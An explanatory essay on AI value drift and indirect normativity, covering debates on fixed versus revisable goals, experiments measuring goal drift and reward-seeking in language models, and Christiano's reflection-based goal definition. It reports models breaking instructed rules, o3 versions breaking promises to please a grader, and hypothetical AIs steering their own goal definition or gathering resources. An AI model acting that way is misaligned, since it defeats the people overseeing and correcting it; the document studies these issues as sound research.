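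The averaging test for drift doesn't help in such cases, because an agent can't predict its later estimate unless it can describe the later question now. An agent that knows only Newton's physics has no estimate of how well the lamps will match "from the crews' point of view", because it doesn't think the point of view matters.

Wei Dai raised a similar problem about people, whose values may refer to things, such as free will, that physics doesn't obviously contain. Dai suggested that a general algorithm for translating any ontology into any other might solve many ethical problems at once. Taylor doubts that a satisfactory algorithm exists. One could choose the translation that warps the old ontology least, but Taylor thinks the choice of how to measure warping would be more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

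Dai replied that the failure to find a solution so far is very weak evidence that there isn't one. That seems right, especially since few people have worked on the problem. But Taylor's point about the measure would apply even to a successful algorithm. Designers could specify the measure in advance, which would give the agent a fixed rule for every change of ontology, but they would have to choose that rule as part of the objective.

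A defender of Land's view also argues from competition. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of each better theory of physics, which takes effort. Rivals that simply value intelligence and power don't have to do this work, so they may win. The defender concedes that an agent with a simple goal might get far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals first. It is also unclear how much effort the translation would take. If it took little computing compared with the agent's other work, it would hardly affect the competition.

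### Values that can grow

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why so many discussions of AI assume an outer loop with a fixed goal that directs everything else the system does. An agent that already has this structure has reason to protect its goal, but that doesn't explain how it would get the structure. Humans became far more capable than other apes without this structure. People's goals often change, and they often welcome the change.

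In a later essay, nostalgebraist went further and argued that values worth having must be open to revision. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a kind of magnetic material, at thirty. A mind with a fixed goal would have the abilities of the thirty-year-old, and eventually of something much older, but would use them all to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It could understand that the idea was confused and still not want to improve it.

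In another of nostalgebraist's examples, a parent claims to love their child no matter what, then hears of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's. The parent now says their love had conditions after all. According to nostalgebraist, people have to be able to respond this way when their picture of the world grows, because they care about things in the world and their understanding of those things can change.

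One commenter who liked the essay disagreed about this example, saying that the parent's love was always a response to certain features of the child and that the parent has only learned to describe it more accurately. The change would then be a discovery. It could also be a choice, if nothing about the parent's earlier love settled what to feel about a child with Napoleon's mind. The growing child's interests are harder to explain as a discovery, because it is difficult to see how loving spaceships at eight could already imply a preference for spin glasses.

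In reply to nostalgebraist's original question, Rob Bensinger said that goals probably start out unstable and become more stable, because stable agents are better at steering the future. He compares an agent whose goals keep changing to a group of agents fighting over resources. In his example, Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf switches off whatever Alice has switched on. Both see value in having a lasting goal, though they disagree about which one it should be. Alice therefore has reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The two could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to an endless struggle.

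This explains why an agent might want to stop a conflict between its goals. It applies less well to the child who loved spaceships, since the eighteen-year-old isn't undoing the eight-year-old's work every month. Another commenter noted that the general claim, that only agents with a consistent goal are reflectively stable, is not a theorem. Agents that accept any outcome above some standard may be an exception.

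Quintin Pope doubts that learning systems have a single goal. He pictures a range of possible values that become active in different situations and change with experience. Such a system can have good reason to add a value. Suppose someone has to choose between charities, and their values, "don't steal" and "be nice", give little guidance. They might adopt utilitarianism to decide, then find that it implies they should sometimes steal. Because of their older values, they would feel pressure to restrict, modify or reject it. Pope thinks this is roughly how moral philosophy works, and that many learning systems would do something similar.

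Pope and Bensinger disagree less than they first appear to. Pope expects the parts of a sufficiently rational system to agree on a joint policy, which would make the system act as if it had a utility function. Their main disagreement is whether that function would stay the same when the system met a new kind of problem.

Vladimir Nesov thinks nostalgebraist conflated the question of whether human values are a fixed goal with the question of whether minds without fixed goals will build minds that have them. Nesov agrees that human values aren't a fixed goal. But he expects people to be tempted to build minds with fixed goals, because a mind with a fixed goal is the most efficient at achieving it, and leaving most of the universe unused would be an enormous waste. He even thinks people should eventually build such minds to manage the universe. A commenter who prefers Pope's picture considered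 this poor evidence that fixed goals would prevail.

Nesov's distinction matters for nostalgebraist's hope of avoiding such minds. If agents with changeable values tend to build successors with fixed ones, making the first powerful AI open to persuasion only postpones the problem. Its designers would also have to know what kind of successor it would build.

### What experiments on language models can show

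Language models make these questions more practical, since developers now give them goals to pursue over hundreds of steps. When a model changes its behaviour, observers can't tell directly whether it has changed its objective or its estimate of what the objective requires. With another person, we usually assume some familiar desires and work out their beliefs from what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is harder with language models because both their beliefs and their drives are uncertain. Many combinations of beliefs and drives could produce the same behaviour.

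An early attempt to test models' preferences shows how difficult it is to keep beliefs and values apart. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers card A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and when asked whether it wanted to remove a cycle, it always said yes.

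Lucassen and colleagues took this readiness as a warning that more capable models might abandon unstable preferences, including the ones that keep them aligned. But the objective in Dominion is to win, and the cards are only means to that. A cycle in preferences among cards is a mistake about how to win, so a model that removes it could be improving its estimate of the same objective, as the chess engine did when it gave up its queen move.

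Later experiments gave models an explicit objective and measured how far their actions drifted from it. In 2025 Arike and colleagues had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed each model towards the other goal for 30 steps. The drift score measured how much less of the budget went to stocks matching the instructions than in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. More forceful instructions reduced these scores significantly.

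Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 runs. To find the cause, they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, which is neither a revised estimate nor obviously a new objective. Further tests were consistent with this, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

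By March 2026, models drifted much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But several of them drifted when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini didn't follow its goal perfectly until the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already invested in other stocks. Menon and colleagues suggest that it may have been uncertain about the intended goal or may have read the instructions in a way that suited preferences it already had, but the score is the same in both cases.

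The direction of the drift gives some evidence about such preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks, with ten runs for each condition. One rule was to put speed first and rely on a stored login instead of checking it again, while comments in the code argued for the safer method. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly followed the rule.

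Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more easily towards values they already hold strongly, such as security. If so, GPT-5 mini may have kept following an objective from its training when it stopped following the one in its instructions. It may also have treated the comments as evidence that its employer would no longer want the rule followed. The experiment measured violations, so it can't separate these explanations.

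A single drift score can also combine different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it concerns. Neither failure is necessarily common in long tasks. In a test from November 2026, Bai, Jian and colleagues had recent models build 3D games from scratch, averaging about 1,000 model calls per run. They report in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, although the best of them earned under two-thirds of the marks for working features.

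More thinking can change the values a model appears to have. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning shifted models' scores on a standard set of ten human values towards self-enhancement and conservation. Taylor predicts this kind of change, but the shift could also mean that reasoning changes how models interpret the questions. The models named in the paper, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

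*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in a simple grid world that examined models' beliefs separately from their preferences between actions. Changes in whether the models' stated beliefs were correct accounted for only a small fraction of the changes in their actions. The remaining changes weren't necessarily value drift, because a model can also fail to act on what it knows.

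Unchanged behaviour is also poor evidence of unchanged values. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. But readings of its internal state shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice, and its answers shifted too when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

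A more direct method is to change a model's beliefs and see which changes affect its choices. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves like one whose goal is a high score from its grader, the automated process that marks its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

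Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's choices depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is better evidence of a change in aims than a rise in broken promises would be, because the experimenters controlled that belief. But the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, since both would lead it to break the promise in the same cases.

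## Objectives defined by the outcome of long reflection

An AI built to pursue an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship would keep pursuing it after the child had grown up and lost interest. Designers could try to avoid this by defining what is good as whatever a certain person, or humanity as a whole, would conclude is good after thinking for long enough in good conditions. That definition could stay fixed even if the AI never finished working out what it implies.

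EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short wiki entry, uses that name for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, such as by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where their wishes would agree. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a formula for one person:

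U(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

An agent can't maximise this until someone says what the idealised process is.

### A person, a computer and a very long time

Christiano (2012) made the process precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The result was the first exact goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

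The definition starts with a mathematical model of one human brain, a program that turns what the person perceives into what they do. Designers could write this program by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or have an AI infer it from observations of a real person. Kosoy warns that other agents could manipulate the second method by running simulations to mislead the AI.

Next, the definition places the modelled person in a simulated environment with a powerful computer and lets them think. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes this step as centuries of reflection on the nature of the good. The person could also use the computer to enhance themselves or to build AI systems that help them. R is the whole program, including the person and the environment.

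Finally, R returns the person's answer. This could be a utility function, but Christiano thought it would more likely be a single number, which the AI tries to maximize. A fixed program's output can still depend on the AI's choice if the program's calculation refers to what the AI does, which is also how the digit agent's symbol *U* worked. In later discussions, Christiano imagined the person giving each possible action a score between 0 and 1. With either kind of output, the designers don't have to decide in advance which description of the world a utility function should apply to, because the person in R can work that out.

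Arbital proposes delegating decision theory in the same way, which partly answers Nesov's complaint that a goal stated in one sentence leaves out a prior and a decision theory. But the AI still needs principles to act on before it knows what R would recommend, and they must be good enough that it accepts corrections later.

Nobody expects the AI to run R, which would take far too long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares R's output to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate how many there are, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime.

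The AI would have to estimate R's output in a similar way. Suppose there are two plans for the distant future, and the AI thinks R is equally likely to favour either. The plan R favours is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing. Committing to one plan now has an expected value of 50. If keeping both plans possible reduces the value by 5 and the AI will eventually learn which one R favours, waiting is worth 95. So before it knows much about R, the AI has reason to gather resources and avoid irreversible choices.

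Christiano hoped that if people can reason about what R would return, an AI as intelligent as people could too, perhaps by watching them or asking them questions. But R is a mathematical object, so what living people say is evidence about its output only if the AI understands how R's definition came from them. Christiano worried that an AI might not make that connection, or that it might decide it was living in a simulation whose creators had perverse motives and draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. He expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid both problems.

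One critic compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the Moon where people could work on the problem. The critic assumed that somebody has to run R. Another commenter worried that the AI might try to run R anyway and use up the universe as computing hardware. Like the digit agent, the AI should compute only while the benefit exceeds the loss, including whatever value R would place on the things the AI destroys. This protects people only if the AI already assigns substantial probability to R valuing them.

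Kosoy raised a more technical difficulty. To the AI, R is an arbitrary program that takes too much computation to run, with no obvious structure that would help it learn to predict the output. Christiano's definition is exact, but he agreed that no known technique could produce an agent that pursues a goal defined so abstractly.

### Drift inside a fixed definition

Once someone has written R in full, its output is as fixed as a digit of π, but the person inside it can still change for the worse. They might talk themselves into a terrible mistake or build a helper that takes control of them. R then returns whatever they say, and the AI treats it as correct.

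The AI is like the first of Yudkowsky's two calculators, the one that works out a sum, because R has a definite output and the AI can be wrong about it. The person in R could also be wrong about what is good, which is the question they are trying to answer. But the definition makes their answer correct whatever it is, like the display of the second calculator. The tests for drift can't detect the person's error, because they check the AI's estimates of R's output, not whether the person still cares about what they cared about at the start.

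In a forum discussion of how such drift might spread in related schemes, one researcher imagined dividing a long deliberation among short-lived copies of a person called Som, each of which works for an hour. The researcher wanted to prove by induction that Som's values would survive, starting from the assumption that almost no single page of outside text could corrupt them within an hour. If uncorrupted copies write only harmless pages, then the copies that read those pages also stay uncorrupted, and so on.

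Wei Dai replied that the copies have to pass information to each other to do work that would take one person days or years. Even without intending harm, one copy might reach a mistaken philosophical conclusion that damages its values, then pass the argument on. If such mistakes were purely random, the designers could run the process several times with different random noise and combine the results. This doesn't help if Som tends to find that argument convincing, either by nature or because of the strange conditions.

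Majority voting among stored copies of a utility function can protect it from damage, but only because each copy is usually undamaged. If 55 copies of Som judge a mistaken argument independently and each has a 60% chance of accepting it, the majority will accept it about 93% of the time. Voting therefore makes the error more likely than relying on one copy.

Dai also doubted the starting assumption. Someone with a model of Som and fairly crude optimisation methods might be able to write a corrupting page. The system's answers also enter the outside world and influence later questions, so a person could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to construct such a page. The researcher agreed that these objections were reasonable and had no good response to them, but had only meant to show what form an argument for safety could take.

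Dai thought that a rigorous argument would require a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. This might take the form of instructions that people could follow safely, or algorithms for reasoning about philosophical problems in a formal language. Dai wasn't optimistic about either, because the instructions would be in imprecise natural language and followed by people with unknown weaknesses, and researchers are far from knowing how to write the algorithms.

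Christiano's approach lets deliberation continue long enough that we expect it to have converged adequately. This requires predicting what people will do as they reflect, but it doesn't require a theory of how their minds are structured. More time should help with mistakes that people correct by thinking further, but it doesn't help with mistakes that stop them from wanting to correct anything.

If a person has even a 1% chance each century of making a mistake they will never undo, they have less than a 1% chance of avoiding one for 500 centuries. By then their values may be very stable, but those values are almost certainly wrong by the person's original standard. Convergence is good evidence that the values are right only if the risk of permanent mistakes falls quickly enough, as with the risks of self-modification.

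Another critic argues that R can't define human values because we can already describe ways it might fail, such as social pressure or people becoming twisted by their unusual environment. Defenders of such schemes answer that the people in R can notice any problem we can notice now, and take precautions. That seems right as long as their judgment is sound. But the critic is right that R's output isn't good by definition. If we can imagine rejecting the output because the people in R went mad, we must be judging it by some other standard.

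The choice of person matters too. One early supporter of the plan worried that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

### Whether the agent can influence the answer

An agent that maximises whatever its programmer wants has a reason to change what the programmer wants. R seems to rule this out, because the AI can't send a message to a hypothetical person. Wei Dai still worried that the AI's choices might lead that person to output a goal that was easy to maximise. On reflection, Dai considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

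The AI could influence the choice of goal through the person's predictions of its behavior. Suppose the person in R is choosing between a demanding goal, on which the AI can score 60, and an easy one, on which it can score 100. They use their computer to predict what the AI would do with each goal. An accurate prediction depends on the AI's actual policy, much as the predictor's payment in counterfactual mugging depends on the agent's policy. The AI therefore has reason to adopt a policy of behaving badly under the demanding goal and well under the easy one, so that the person picks the easy one.

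The simplest defence is for the people in R to ignore the AI. One commenter called this a reverse AI-box problem, because the usual aim is to keep an AI inside a sealed computer, whereas here it is to keep the AI out of the program that defines its goal. R would take no input, and the people inside would not run the outer AI or any other AI they didn't trust. R would then be like Armstrong's envelope, whose contents were fixed before the agent could affect them.

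Christiano answered that once the people in R were powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because that is how they would control it. They can reward the AI for acting well only if R's output depends on what it does. The commenter replied that the AI is supposed to control the final number by improving the world, but should not control the people who decide how to calculate it.

Dai suggested that Christiano would treat this distinction as a safety rule that the people in R might relax once they understood enough theory to do so safely. They could, for instance, simulate part of the AI to see how it would respond to different goals. The defence then depends on whether they correctly judge when they are ready, so drift inside R could also expose them to outside influence.

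Other agents might also interfere. *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection, which Christiano agreed was serious, but does not describe it because it relied on a topic the forum had banned. The replies suggest the objection involved blackmail. Presumably, the people in R might predict that some powerful agent would carry out a threat unless they produced the goal it wanted.

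Yudkowsky replied that blackmail endangers any AI with certain kinds of decision theory, whether its designers specify its goal directly or indirectly, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium in which blackmail doesn't work. Another commenter thought the people in R could refuse to bargain until they understood bargaining well enough, but thought it more likely that the outer AI would lose a bargain and abandon R altogether. If so, even a perfectly careful person in R could not protect the goal.

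### When reflection has no single answer

A fully specified reflection process R that eventually halts has one output, even if nobody ever learns it. But the phrase "what I would value after reflection" may not have one answer, because it doesn't specify which version of R to use.

Kosoy gives an example of an answer that is merely unknown. An alien species considers "rubes" sacred and "bleggs" abhorrent. The aliens all agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. Kosoy stipulates that with enough time to think, they would conclude that blue cubes are rubes. An AI serving them should therefore value blue cubes, just as the digit agent should value Act A if the digit is odd.

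Suppose instead that the answer depends on the order in which the aliens consider arguments. Those who think about shape first conclude that blue cubes are rubes, and those who think about colour first conclude that they are bleggs. Neither group ever reconsiders. Suppose also that saving a blue cube is worth 100 if it is a rube and nothing if it is a blegg.

If the AI's definition specifies that shape is considered first but the AI hasn't worked out the result, it is logically uncertain and, like the digit agent, can find out by computing. If the definition specifies only "after enough thought", the AI can calculate the result of each order and still not know what to do. Splitting its credence evenly would value the cube at 50, but the definition doesn't specify any value for that number to estimate.

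Designers could remove the ambiguity by having R average over every order of the arguments, which for ten arguments means 3,628,800 orders. But they would still have to decide how much weight to give each order, which arguments to include and when two arguments count as one. Each decision might change the average.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They have to actively create themselves, often in the here and now. On this view, someone who already values a thing can be mistaken about how to get it. But a hypothetical self has authority over what they should value only if they choose to give it that authority, and several hypothetical selves may be equally good candidates. If Carlsmith is right, choosing R is partly a choice of values, as well as a choice of method for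 discovering them.

A writer with a similar view compares morality to athletic fitness. Someone who sets out to become as fit as possible might learn that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways. More study of fitness won't settle which kind to pursue. They can pick one or remain indifferent without making a mistake.

The same writer doubts that more time and information would change what it feels like to decide what to value. A person who avoided forming any convictions until the right answer became obvious might reflect forever. The designers of R would have to impose a deadline or choose someone willing to commit, and either choice could affect the result.

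In an older discussion, Wei Dai and Nesov considered whether arguments reveal preferences or change them. Dai didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and saw no way to find out except by listening to arguments. Nesov thought that an argument that changes a person's preference is bad by the standard of the original preference, but that refusing to listen leaves them with a poor understanding of what they want. He thought a person should never aim to modify their preference, only to work out what it implies, which doesn't change the preference, just as running a program doesn't change the program.

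Another participant replied that human preferences aren't separate from the rest of the mind. Hunger, tiredness or a pleasant memory can affect what someone concludes in a discussion of morality. Nesov's picture fits R well, because R specifies the person's initial state and everything that happens to them. It less clearly fits a living person, whose preference might not determine which influences like hunger are part of their reasoning and which interfere with it.

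Designers who could predict R's output might test for this by varying R's details slightly. If small changes led to very different values, they would know that their definition depended on arbitrary choices. Kosoy expected that natural methods of extracting a person's values would all give results similar enough for a good future. Agreement between versions of R would support that expectation, but it wouldn't rule out a mistake they all shared, such as accepting a bad argument that every copy of Som finds convincing.

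### Inferring values without specifying the deliberation

Later proposals are meant to depend less on one imaginary environment. Kosoy suggested inferring a person's utility function from a model of how they make decisions, including their logical uncertainty. The inference would give most weight to situations where they had time to think.

In Kosoy's example, a sick person thinks there is a 90% chance that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, and sees the result of a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. If they have to choose immediately, they take the homeopathic pill because they haven't worked out what the trial implies. If they have time to realise that the result shows which treatment works, they take the conventional pill. The utility function that best explains both choices rewards taking whichever pill works. An AI using this function would give them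 the conventional pill, even if they usually chose the homeopathic one.

Christiano doubted that this avoids the need to model reflection. He used a committee as a test case. Kosoy had shown that if a committee's members cooperate perfectly, its choices maximise some weighted sum of their utility functions. For two members, this is

U = *c* × U₁ + (1 − *c*) × U₂

where *c* is between 0 and 1. Christiano objected that real committees haven't reached such an efficient compromise. Their past decisions may not reveal what bargain they would accept after more discussion, except by predicting that discussion. Coherent extrapolated volition faces the same difficulty with everyone on Earth as the committee.

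Training posed another problem. Kosoy hoped to create many artificial agents with known utility functions and teach a system to infer those functions from the agents' behaviour. Christiano pointed out that a system can learn as well as possible from such examples and still be unable to judge a new plan correctly. Similarly, anyone can create a factoring problem with a known answer by multiplying two large primes, but this doesn't enable them to factor a number that someone else gives them. Kosoy agreed that generating examples was not enough.

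MetaEthical AI, a proposal by June Ku, makes more use of people's own standards for changing their values. It searches a model of a person's brain for higher-order norms, the criteria the person uses to judge their other values, and applies a procedure modelled on a parliament. The procedure has to simulate how the brain would continue in particular circumstances, so Ku includes a correction for the distortion those circumstances introduce.

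A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also worried that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very under-determined, and that much of what remains comes from their environment and status games. Some of those games may make people want to protect their current views from further reflection. If a person endorses that wish, correcting for it would override one of the standards the proposal is meant to respect.

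Some researchers would rather leave the deliberation to real people in the future than program an AI with a procedure for finding values. Christiano and colleagues moved in that direction in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In their version, a person today picks which possible near-future people they would trust to decide for them. Those people pick others further ahead, and so on, until the people chosen understand enough to judge the distant future. The AI has to predict only people who live in the real world under its protection, rather than someone alone in an imaginary room for centuries.

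Dai asked whether the AI could make those predictions. The chain might lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can be good at gaining power without being good at predicting such people. Christiano answered that the chosen people should be very similar to those who will actually exist. Dai also asked how to get advice about the present from people who are busy with their own lives, since copying them into a simulation would bring back the artificial environment. Christiano proposed asking them only what they wanted their own future to be like.

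Christiano acknowledged that this doesn't always work. The AI compares possible futures by how well it can satisfy the people in them. Someone in one of those futures might become wise enough to see that something in their past had gone badly wrong. If they report it, the AI may choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a reason to say they are satisfied. Christiano had no clear way to handle this, although he thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of the same problem.
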